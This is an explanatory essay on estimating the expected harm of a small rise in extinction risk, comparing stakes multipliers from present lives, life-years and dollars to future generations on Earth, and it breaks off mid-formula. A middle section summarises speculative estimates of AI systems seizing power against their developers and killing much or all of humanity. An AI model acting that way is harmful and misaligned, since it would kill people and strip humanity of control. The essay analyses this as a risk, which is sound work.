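# Choosing the stakes in an expected-harm estimate of extinction risk

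## What the estimate multiplies, and why the result varies so much

An expected-harm estimate of extinction risk puts a number on the harm that one person does by making human extinction slightly more likely. It is the product of two factors:

expected harm = probability shift × stakes multiplier

The probability shift is the chance of extinction if the person does the work minus the chance if they do not. The stakes multiplier is the number that represents what extinction would take away, usually a number of lives.

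People often use this calculation in public arguments about artificial intelligence. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) used it to defend work on AI safety. He wrote that if mathematicians could lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. By the same arithmetic, someone whose work raises the chance by 0.1% causes over eight million expected deaths.

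### Expected value

An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. If a cyclist leaves a $600 bicycle unlocked outside a shop, in a town where thieves take one in every 200 bicycles left that way, her expected loss is $3. On any one stop she loses either nothing or $600, but $3 is her average loss per stop over a great many stops, and it is the sensible figure to weigh against the bother of carrying a lock.

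Physicists faced the same arithmetic on a much larger scale around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was preparing to start a new particle collider. Some people feared that it might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would set off a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. One group of physicists used astronomical evidence to put an upper bound of one in fifty million (2 × 10^-8) on the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life. They called the bound safe and stringent. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) multiplied it by a world population of six billion and got 120 deaths. The same calculation with a second group's most conservative bound, one in a hundred thousand, gives 60,000 deaths.

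These were upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it, and there were strong theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not exist. So Kent had not shown that the collider would kill 120 people on average. He argued that a bound of that size could not reassure anyone by itself. He estimated that to be consistent with ordinary policy on radiation hazards, the risk of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 10^-15 a year, even if the lives of future generations were given no value.

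Someone can therefore be almost certain to make no difference and still have a large expected harm. It is tempting to round "almost certainly no difference" down to "no difference", and for most everyday risks the rounding is innocent. It goes wrong when the outcome is enormous, and it goes wrong in a way that is easy to see once many people do it. Suppose that a thousand people each add one chance in a million to the risk of extinction. Together they add about 0.1%, which is the amount that Gowers thought it plainly worthwhile to remove. If each of the thousand contributions counted for nothing, the total would count for nothing too. (Whether this reasoning still holds when the probabilities become vanishingly small is a matter of real dispute, but one in a million is not an exotic number. People buy insurance against risks of roughly that order.)

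### A researcher and one microdoom

Suppose an AI researcher's work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Some people who work on AI risk call a one-in-a-million absolute change in the probability of existential catastrophe a microdoom. The figure here is an assumption with no measurement behind it, and many real researchers may have a smaller or larger effect, or may make extinction less likely. It is also a net figure, which already allows for the possibility that someone else would have taken the job and done much the same work. Fixing the probability change leaves only the stakes multiplier to argue about.

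A risk of this size may have featured in at least one real decision. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have halted the first bomb tests if the calculated chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent, who recounts the episode, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe suspected that Compton had invented it on the spot. Taken at face value, Compton's threshold was three microdooms, or about 7,000 expected deaths given the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945.

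A microdoom is an absolute change in risk, meaning a difference between two probabilities, so a rise from 10% to 10.0001% is one microdoom, and so is a rise from 50% to 50.0001%. A relative change is a fraction of the existing risk. Raising a 10% risk by one millionth of itself adds only a tenth of a microdoom. Everyday phrasing often leaves unclear which kind of change is meant. When Gowers speaks of reducing the probability by 0.1%, his figure of eight million lives shows that he means an absolute cut, because 0.1% of everyone alive is a little over eight million people. A relative cut of 0.1% in a 10% risk would have given about 800,000. The expected harm of an absolute change doesn't depend on the overall level of risk, so people who disagree about that level can still agree on the expected harm of a microdoom.

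Extinction is also distinct from existential catastrophe, the broader category that the microdoom officially refers to. Extinction means that no humans are left. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a world where people survive but have permanently lost all control to AI systems. In popular discussion, people use "doom" for both. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the word for literal extinction and others for wider kinds of collapse.

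If half of all existential catastrophes left everybody alive, a microdoom would mean 4,000 expected deaths among people now living instead of 8,000, though the loss to the long-run future might be nearly as great. In the researcher's case, the whole microdoom is extinction risk, so this complication does not arise.

### The same act at three prices

About eight billion people are alive today. If the stakes multiplier counts only their deaths, the researcher's expected harm is eight billion divided by a million, or 8,000 deaths. But extinction would also prevent future people from existing, and there could be a great many of them. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, 2021) supplies the two larger multipliers in common use, which are 10^14 lives (a hundred trillion) for a future confined to Earth and 10^24 for a future that may include space settlement and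 digital minds.

| What the multiplier counts | Stakes multiplier | Expected harm of one microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people alive now | 8 × 10^9 | about 8,000 deaths |
| Future generations on Earth | 10^14 | 10^8 lives (a hundred million) |
| Space settlement and digital minds | 10^24 | 10^18 lives (a billion billion) |

The researcher does the same thing in each row. In the first, the expected harm is comparable to the death of everyone in a small town. In the second, it exceeds the usual estimates of the Second World War's death toll. The third has no sensible comparison, since a one-in-a-million chance of losing that future comes out more than a hundred million times worse than the certain death of everyone now alive. Some writers use figures well above 10^24.

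Two claims account for the difference between the estimate at the top of the table and the one at the bottom. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, makes both. The first is that the expected future population is enormous, even on conservative assumptions. The second is the moral claim that all the consequences of an action matter, and that how much they matter does not depend on when they happen. Critics can dispute either claim, and the objections to one have little to do with the objections to the other.

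The moral claim raises questions in population ethics, the branch of philosophy about choices that affect how many people will exist. Two positions there matter most for the multiplier. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy lives improves it. The loss from extinction then includes the wellbeing of everyone who would have lived, as well as what the living lose. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper describes people who hold this view as caring "about making lives good but not about making good lives". For them, the absence of future people is not much of a loss.

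### How much the probability is in dispute

Most public argument about AI and extinction is about the probability, and people disagree widely on it. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the psychologist Julian Kauk (2026) compared the answers of language models with those of 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Both were asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, which indicates a long tail of high estimates.

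Prominent individuals disagree even more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, that the probability is effectively zero. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in a note titled *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites higher figures of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

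Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Irving gave no time horizon in the statement that Klainerman cites, while Williams was speaking of the next three years and assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Other surveys cover outcomes milder than extinction. In May and June 2026, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. Its median forecast for such an event by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. An event that killed one person in ten would be terrible, but it would leave most people alive and probably most of humanity's future intact, so it would need a quite different multiplier.

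Estimates still differ widely even when everyone answers the same question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

This dispute does not change the expected harm of one contributor if the researcher's shift is stipulated at one microdoom. It does matter if the shift is derived from the total risk. Suppose the researcher accounts for one part in a hundred thousand of the total risk from AI, a fraction invented for illustration. If the total risk is 10%, her share is one microdoom. At 0.1%, close to the sceptics' figure, her share is a hundredth of a microdoom, and the expected harm is 80 deaths among people alive today. At 70%, her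 share is seven microdooms and the expected harm is 56,000 deaths, 700 times as many. Yampolskiy's 99% would raise that ratio to nearly a thousand.

That range is large, but it is still smaller than the smallest step between multipliers in the table, from people alive now to future generations on Earth, which raises the result by a factor of about 12,500. Going from the top row to the bottom raises it by a factor of more than a hundred trillion. Two people could agree on AI timelines, safety techniques and the probability of extinction, and still report expected harms that differ by fourteen orders of magnitude.

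The one exception is someone who puts the probability at exactly zero, which makes the product zero whatever the multiplier. A very small probability can still give a large product, since with a multiplier of 10^24 even a billionth of a microdoom comes to a billion expected lives.

### What has to be settled about a multiplier

The first question about any of these multipliers is how large it is, which is mostly a matter of fact and forecasting. The answer depends on how long the human species might last, how many people the Earth can support, whether anyone will settle other star systems, and what else might kill humanity off later even if it survives this danger. A multiplier of 10^14 based on the assumption that nothing else goes wrong for a very long time will shrink if that assumption is dropped.

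The estimate also depends on whether preventing future lives is a harm at all. Someone who holds a person-affecting view might accept that extinction would prevent 10^14 lives but deny that this is bad for the people who would never exist. Better astronomy or demography would not change that person's mind. A pessimist who expects the long-run future to contain more suffering than happiness could even count preventing it as a gain.

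The last question is whether a contributor is responsible for all of that harm. An outcome can be very bad without each person who made it slightly more likely being responsible for all of its badness, and responsibility for a death may differ in kind from responsibility for a life that never begins. A total utilitarian, who judges acts only by the wellbeing they produce, will see little left to decide here. Others could agree that the loss of the future would be the worst part of extinction and still hold that the researcher must first justify the risk she imposes on people who are already alive.

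## Counting only the people alive now

The smallest multiplier counts only people alive today, and the main estimates of their number agree closely. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for 1 July 2026 as 8,300,678,395, taken from the 2024 edition of the UN's population estimates, which the UN Population Division still presents as its flagship report. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. Using the UN figure, the researcher's microdoom comes to 8,300 expected deaths instead of the rounded 8,000, a difference that doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

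The date of the catastrophe matters a little more. The Census Bureau expects the world's population to peak at 10.6 billion in 2092. An extinction in that year would kill over two billion more people than one today, but most of its victims have not been born yet. Lewis (2018) explains in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that some person-affecting views count only people who exist now. Others also count anyone who will exist whatever we do, so planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer still harms the people it kills. Even the wider count raises the multiplier by less than a third.

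### Deaths, life-years and dollars

A count of deaths gives a newborn's death the same weight as a ninety-year-old's. Counting the years of life lost, or life-years, accounts for how much longer each person would have lived. Lewis subtracted a mean age of 38 from a world life expectancy of 70.5 years to get 32.5 years lost per person, or 247 billion life-years for the 7.6 billion people then alive.

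He called this very naive, and it is probably too low. Life expectancy at birth is an average that includes people who die in infancy, so people who have survived childhood can usually expect to live longer than that. According to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, the world's 15-year-olds in 2005 could expect to reach 73.6 at that year's death rates, already three years more than the figure Lewis used for 2018.

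In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounds the difference to 40 remaining years. For 8.3 billion people, that is 332 billion life-years, so the researcher's expected harm is 332,000 life-years.

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths can change a comparison a good deal. *On the impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality* reports a calculation by Goldstein and Lee in which Americans alive in 2020 had an average of 45.8 years left, while those who would die of Covid had 11.7. At that rate, about 28,000 Covid deaths would account for as many lost years as the researcher's 8,300 expected deaths from extinction, because extinction kills people of every age and Covid mostly killed the old. Counting years also gives an old person's death only a fraction of the weight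 of a child's, which some people think is right and others find offensive.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by scaling up what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If ten thousand people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies routinely use values of around $10 million or more, according to the economist Charles Jones, whose paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) applies them to AI. A microdoom of extinction risk exposes every living person to a one-in-a-million chance of death. At the US value of $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth $10 per person, or $83 billion in total.

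| Unit | Stakes multiplier | Expected harm of one microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 8.3 × 10^9 | 8,300 deaths |
| Life-years, at 40 per person | 3.3 × 10^11 | 332,000 life-years |
| US dollars, at $10 million per life | 8.3 × 10^16 | $83 billion |

The number in the bottom row is larger than the 10^14 lives usually given for future generations on Earth, but only because it uses a different unit. A stakes multiplier is meaningless without its unit, which is easy to leave out when quoting it.

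Unlike the number of people who would die, the money figure also depends heavily on whose willingness to pay is used. Poorer people can pay less to avoid the same risk, so the value of a statistical life is lower in poorer countries. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* estimates a value for each country and then averages them in proportion to population. A US agency that counted only the country's 343 million residents would price the microdoom at $3.4 billion.

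Other ways of pricing deaths can give stranger results. *The Discounted Money Value of Human Life Losses Associated With COVID-19*, a study of ten deaths in Mauritius, valued each death by the years the person had left before reaching a standard life expectancy. When the standard was the world average of 73.2 years, the death of a 76-year-old was valued at zero. When it was the world's highest life expectancy, 88.09 years, the same death was valued at about $250,000. The total alone would not show that one of the ten deaths had been valued at zero.

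Deaths are the simplest unit for the researcher's case. Life-years are useful for comparisons with medicine, and money is useful for deciding how much to spend on reducing a risk.

### Catastrophes with survivors

All these figures assume that everybody dies. That is correct for the researcher, whose microdoom consists entirely of extinction risk. But many estimates concern an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions, and some people might survive a takeover.

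In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of people in expectation and have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction. Much of his reasoning concerns what the AIs would do afterwards. If they expanded industry as fast as they could, they might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials, which would kill everyone unless the AIs had some reason to prevent it. But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough for them to do it.

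He puts the chance of such a preference at perhaps 85%, and the chance that it would fail to protect people at about 20%. It could fail because the AIs were impatient, locked in competition with one another, or bad at acting on tiny priorities. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight preference exists and is enough to protect people. After further adjustments, including one for AIs that care much more than slightly, he gets a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion.

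The takeover itself might also kill people. Greenblatt guesses that if industrial expansion does not cause extinction, the seizure of power would kill about a quarter of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The possibility that AIs actively want people dead adds about another 4% to the chance of extinction. Together with the risk from industrial expansion, these bring the chance of extinction to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is about half of all people. He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative, and the percentages are his judgements, not based on data.

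One reader, replying to the Redwood Research post, accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Another forum commenter doubted that a takeover would kill an intermediate share of the population. The commenter argued that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and the AIs would then either lose or have a reason to kill everyone left. The commenter compared this with fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill around half the passengers. The commenter estimated that a takeover would kill 89% of people in expectation.

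If the researcher's work raised the risk of takeover by one in a million, she would cause about 4,150 expected deaths on Greenblatt's estimate and about 7,400 on the commenter's. So a serious disagreement about what AIs would do after a takeover changes the present-day multiplier by less than a factor of two. Whether a takeover causes extinction matters more to anyone who counts future generations, because on Greenblatt's figures only a quarter of the takeover risk is extinction risk.

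Neither estimate of deaths says how the survivors would live. People under permanent AI control might have lives that are worse than death, and a multiplier that records only deaths gives those lives no cost at all. (Greenblatt counts some drastic changes made to people without their consent as deaths, but that covers only part of the problem.)

### If AI could also lengthen life

The figure of 40 remaining years is based on people ageing and dying much as they do now. Bostrom supposes instead that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could stop ageing. Everyone's risk of death would then stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

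His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, average remaining life goes up when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. On these assumptions, people alive today can expect to live longer with a 90% risk of immediate extinction than with no superintelligence at all. Bostrom says that the right comparison is with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, not with Russian roulette. The threshold depends heavily on how much life there is to gain. If success would add only 20 years, it falls to about 33%.

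If extinction takes another 1,400 years of life from each person instead of 40, the stakes multiplier is 1,400 divided by 40, or 35. The researcher's expected harm rises from 332,000 life-years to 11.6 million, though the expected number of deaths is still 8,300.

The assumption of long lives makes extinction much worse, but it also makes success very valuable, so the estimate should count both. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence would have saved them and given them the same long lives, then each day the researcher brings it forward saves about twenty times as many people as her microdoom kills in expectation. Bringing it forward by about 70 minutes would therefore offset the expected deaths. This assumes that success is nearly certain and that treatments reach everyone at once. If either is doubtful, she would have to bring it forward by more to offset them.

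This does not show that AI researchers do more good than harm. The example assumes that the researcher raises the risk and does not specify whether she speeds up AI. But anyone who counts 1,400 lost years per person as harm also has to count any years of life people gain because she speeds up AI. Otherwise, the calculation includes the promise of AI only when it makes her look worse. Someone who doubts that promise can use 40 years per person and leave out the gain.

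The factor of 35 also depends on valuing a year of life nine centuries from now as much as next year. Bostrom tests this assumption by adding a pure time preference, which counts wellbeing for less only because it comes later. In his formula, with a constant yearly death rate m and a discount rate ρ, a remaining life is worth 1 / (m + ρ) discounted years. At his medium rate of 3%, an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18 years and the very long one about 33. This reduces the factor from 35 to 1.8 and the break-even risk in the simple model from 97% to about 44%.

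Another of his adjustments makes each extra year of life count for less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with a small bonus for playing. The curvature he takes from health economics research would reduce 35 undiscounted years to the equivalent of about 14.

Bostrom also considers what he calls the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but living much longer adds little. This view would remove most of the value of living 1,400 years. He rejects it, arguing that people find extreme old age unattractive mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that old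 people value the time they have left, but much weaker evidence about whether a person would value their nine-hundredth year.

His later models let people delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk, but some of them die waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current level, and 2.5% of the people now alive die each year, the formula in his appendix puts the best launch date nearly nine years away, when the risk is still 32%. The best delay is short in most of his cases, and he ends by suggesting fast progress towards the capability, then possibly a brief pause before full deployment. He considers only people now alive and leaves the interests of future generations to later work.

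### Objections to the longevity calculation

That last restriction has drawn the most criticism, partly because Bostrom is well known for a 2003 argument about the enormous number of future lives at stake. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom has set aside the future people whose importance he did so much to establish. Häggström thinks a disclaimer is not enough, and calls Bostrom's paper a set-up for a motte-and-bailey, in which an author makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one that Bostrom was only working out the consequences of one moral view.

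Häggström also argues that the model leaves out most of what living people want. He cares about future generations, and that is a preference of someone alive now. He expects that if you asked average people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would think the question was mad rather than answer 95% or even 1%. This is a guess, not a survey result, but it identifies a real gap. A person-affecting view need not measure what is good for people by length of life alone, and if the living would hate to see humanity end, then its ending is worse for them than the lost life-years alone. One forum commenter replied that most people's behaviour, including how few children they have, shows that they care mainly about people who already exist. If so, the gap is fairly small.

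His remaining objection is that the paper does not mention consent, which he finds shocking. He would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

Forum commenters raised many of the same points, and Bostrom answered several of them. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one component of a more plausible view, and so worth working out separately. One commenter complained that the surgery analogy ignored the patient's wishes, and Bostrom replied that the patient makes the final decision and can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. The same commenter predicted that people would quote the paper in a motte-and-bailey way, which Bostrom said was plausible.

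Another commenter started from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. Suppose that launching superintelligence would kill 97% of people for certain and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. Average remaining life would be 42 years, compared with 40 without the launch, so the simple model favours launching. The commenter thought that people would overwhelmingly find this deal reprehensible. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the original gamble is worse, because it carries a 97% chance that nobody survives, while the certain version leaves about 250 million people who can have descendants.

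Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out the distribution of benefits and the declining value of extra years, which his later models partly include. He added that killing a random subset of humanity might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were identical. The killing would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians. The commenter answered that very large risks are still acceptable under the later models, and gave the launch at a 32% risk as an example.

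Bostrom's reply works as a defence of his paper, since he never recommended a launch at 97%. But it also shows a limitation of using the present-day population, 8.3 billion, as the multiplier. In expected deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody is the same as killing 8,300 people for certain. Most people would see a difference between the two, either because one involves deliberate killing or because the other could end humanity, and the multiplier accounts for neither reason.

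Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. This is nearly right in the simple model, where any generation with 40 years left should have taken the bet if it had more than a 3% chance of gaining 1,400 years. If it had lost, nobody now alive would exist.

### What present lives alone would justify spending

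The present-day multiplier may leave out a great deal, but it is not small. Lewis wrote his 2018 estimate because he thought many people assumed that reducing extinction risk matters only on the total view. To his knowledge, nobody had yet worked out what it was worth on a person-affecting view.

He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly by year, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would remove one hundredth of that risk. Each year of spending would then remove about 1.3 microdooms and save about 330,000 life-years in expectation. His mean cost was $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He concluded that this was worse value than the best global health programmes but better than much additional healthcare spending in rich countries. At $1 billion for 1.3 microdooms, cancelling out the researcher's microdoom would cost roughly $770 million,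 though this figure depends entirely on his guess about what the project could achieve.

Jones asked how much a whole society should spend to reduce extinction risk. In his model, a person representing the average American divides income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives about ten years later. More spending lowers the risk, but with diminishing returns and only down to a floor. In the main version, the person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations.

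The best level of spending satisfies a simple equation, in which s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption. Dividing a $10 million value of life by average yearly consumption of $56,000 gives about 180 years. Multiplying this by a 1% risk and a cautious effectiveness of 0.01 gives 1.8%, so it could be worth spending that share of GDP to reduce the risk.

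Jones's full baseline calculation gives a much higher answer of 15.8% of GDP a year. He assumes that half of the 1% risk is removable, and that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The answer is higher mainly because effectiveness at the best level of spending is then 0.275, far above the cautious 0.01. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. If it is 0.1%, the best amount to spend is nothing, because even the first dollar would do more good as consumption.

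He varies the effectiveness of spending over almost the whole possible range, along with the other uncertain quantities, rather than estimating it empirically. In ten million simulations, with the extinction risk anywhere from 0% to 2%, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1% in about 65%. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity during the Covid pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

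The average is therefore less informative than the spread. Whether a selfish society should spend a large part of its income on AI risk or none of it depends mostly on how large the risk is and whether money can reduce it. The researcher's expected harm depends only on her microdoom and the value of the lives at risk, so estimating it doesn't require an answer to either question. Someone who accepts Jones's value of $10 million per American life has to put that harm in the billions of dollars, even without counting people not yet born.

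Jones then adds what he calls a modest amount of altruism. He counts one future generation the same size as the present one, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because its members will have their whole lives ahead of them. This triples the stakes and raises the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk from 15.8% to 29.5% in the baseline case, and from 8.1% to 18.4% on average across simulations. Spending less than triples because each further reduction in risk costs more than the last. A contributor's expected harm, however, rises in direct proportion to the stakes. Counting 10^14 future lives would mean counting about 12,000 generations the size of the present one.

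## Adding future generations on Earth

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two steps is greater. He believed most people would choose the step from peace to the war with survivors, but he thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much greater.

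If only people alive now count, the majority is right. At today's population, a war that kills 99% of people causes about 8.2 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 1% adds only 83 million more. Parfit's reason for disagreeing was that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of that possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. A war that kills everyone rules out the rest of that history, while a war with survivors leaves it possible, provided that the surviving 1% can rebuild.

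Parfit expected two groups with very different values to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the happiness that extinction would prevent. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. The highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. This group reaches the same ranking without counting lives, so a multiplier measured in lives captures only the utilitarians' reason.

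### From centuries to lives

To get an Earth-bound multiplier, one multiplies the time that humanity might last by the number of people who live in each period. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* gets its "restricted" estimate from a million years, or 10,000 centuries, with ten billion lives in each century:

10^4 centuries × 10^10 lives per century = 10^14 lives

Greaves and MacAskill meant this estimate to be very cautious. It assigns zero probability to space settlement and digital minds, which they think are likely enough to raise the expected number enormously.

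In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom assumed that a billion people would live on Earth at any moment for the next billion years. That gives 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. On that figure, the researcher's microdoom means a loss of ten billion expected lives, more than the number of people now alive.

MacAskill's popular book *What We Owe the Future* gives a number five times larger again, based on ten billion people living on Earth for 500 million years. Geruso and Spears (2023) write in *With a Whimper* that the book prints 954 stick figures, each representing ten billion people, over five pages, and that MacAskill reports the full number would take five million stick figures and twenty thousand pages.

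*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) calls 10^16 a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives. (It places only about 10^8 of these in the next hundred years, which must be a slip, since that is less than a single year's births.) So two figures that their users regard as cautious differ by a factor of a hundred, because Bostrom assumes a tenth of the population for a thousand times as long.

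A second way to reach 10^14 is to suppose, as Greaves and colleagues do, that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for the full billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is 10^7 centuries, so the expected number of lives is 0.001 × 10^7 × 10^10 = 10^14. They think it would be hubristic to be more than 99.9% sure that humanity will not last that long.

Both routes start from round figures chosen to be low, so their agreement is no evidence that the number is right. The futures involved are also quite different. On the first route humanity definitely lasts a million years, while on the second the whole expected value comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity survives to the end of the Earth's habitable period. If that chance were 10%, the number would be 10^16.

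### How long humanity might last

Greaves and MacAskill collect several benchmarks for the duration. The table applies their ten billion lives per century to each.

| Benchmark | Years | Future lives | Expected harm of one microdoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction risk, from the age of our species | 87,000 | 8.7 × 10^12 | 8.7 million lives |
| Mammal species | 0.5–6 million | 5 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 | 50–600 million lives |
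| Interval between mass extinctions | 30–100 million | 3 × 10^15 to 10^16 | 3–10 billion lives |
| Earth remains habitable | 1 billion | 10^17 | 100 billion lives |

The top row comes from a paper by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. *Homo sapiens* has existed for more than 200,000 years, which would be surprising if asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes had a high chance of wiping it out in any given year. From this, the researchers estimated that humanity could expect to last at least another 87,000 years if it faced only natural risks. The true natural risk is probably lower than that figure implies, because a species facing a constant risk of one in 87,000 a year would have only about a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years.

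Other species give a longer estimate. Hominin species (humans and our extinct close relatives) lasted around a million years each, and the 10^14 figure uses that duration. But humans are unusual mammals because they live on every continent, store food, and can detect some asteroids in advance. A drought or disease that would wipe out a species confined to one region would leave most of humanity unaffected. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think that the longer benchmarks deserve some weight too. A species can also disappear from the fossil record by evolving into another one, and they count any descendants of ours with comparable moral status as human.

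The comparison is also too generous, as they acknowledge in a footnote, because the mammals in the fossil record had no technology such as nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. All four benchmarks concern natural dangers, while the researcher in the running example is adding to a human-made risk. The benchmarks are best read as estimates of how long humanity could last if it stopped endangering itself. Allowing for the risks it might create later would shorten all four.

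The longer benchmarks still greatly affect an expected value, even for someone who doubts them. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% chance of there being no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises it a hundredfold. This sort of multiplier is therefore far more sensitive to small amounts of optimism than to pessimism.

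### How many people will be born

The population half of the calculation gets less attention, perhaps because ten billion per century sounds modest. More than ten billion people will be born this century. Greaves and MacAskill supported their figure with a 2019 UN projection that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100, and with estimates of the Earth's carrying capacity (how many people it could support), most of which are above five billion. But carrying capacity does not determine how many children people will choose to have.

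Demographers now expect world population to peak instead of leveling off. The United Nations' *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024) gives a maximum of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and 10.2 billion by 2100, 700 million fewer than the UN had expected a decade earlier. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from around 30% ten years before.

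A population peak late in the century hardly affects the next hundred years, but it raises the question of what comes after. The demographer Samir KC has extended a standard set of scenarios to 2300, and his research institute, IIASA, summarised the results in *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026). In the central scenario, the population is about 4.2 billion in 2300, 58% below its level in 2100. The four scenarios range from about one billion to more than 15 billion people in 2300, although in 2100 the highest is only 1.6 times the lowest. An earlier study, reported in Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, has a median of 7.5 billion for 2300 and a range of 2 to 26 billion.

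Fertility explains most of the spread. Where few children die young, a population replaces itself if women have about 2.05 children each on average. Below that level, each generation is smaller than the last, and the shrinkage compounds. In KC's central scenario, fertility converges to 1.75 children per woman.

### If fertility never recovers

Suppose that fertility settled permanently at 1.66 children per woman, the US level in 2020. Each generation would then be 1.66 / 2.05, or about 81%, of the size of the one before. A shrinking series of this kind has a finite total, however long it runs:

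all future births = births in the first generation / (1 − 0.81)

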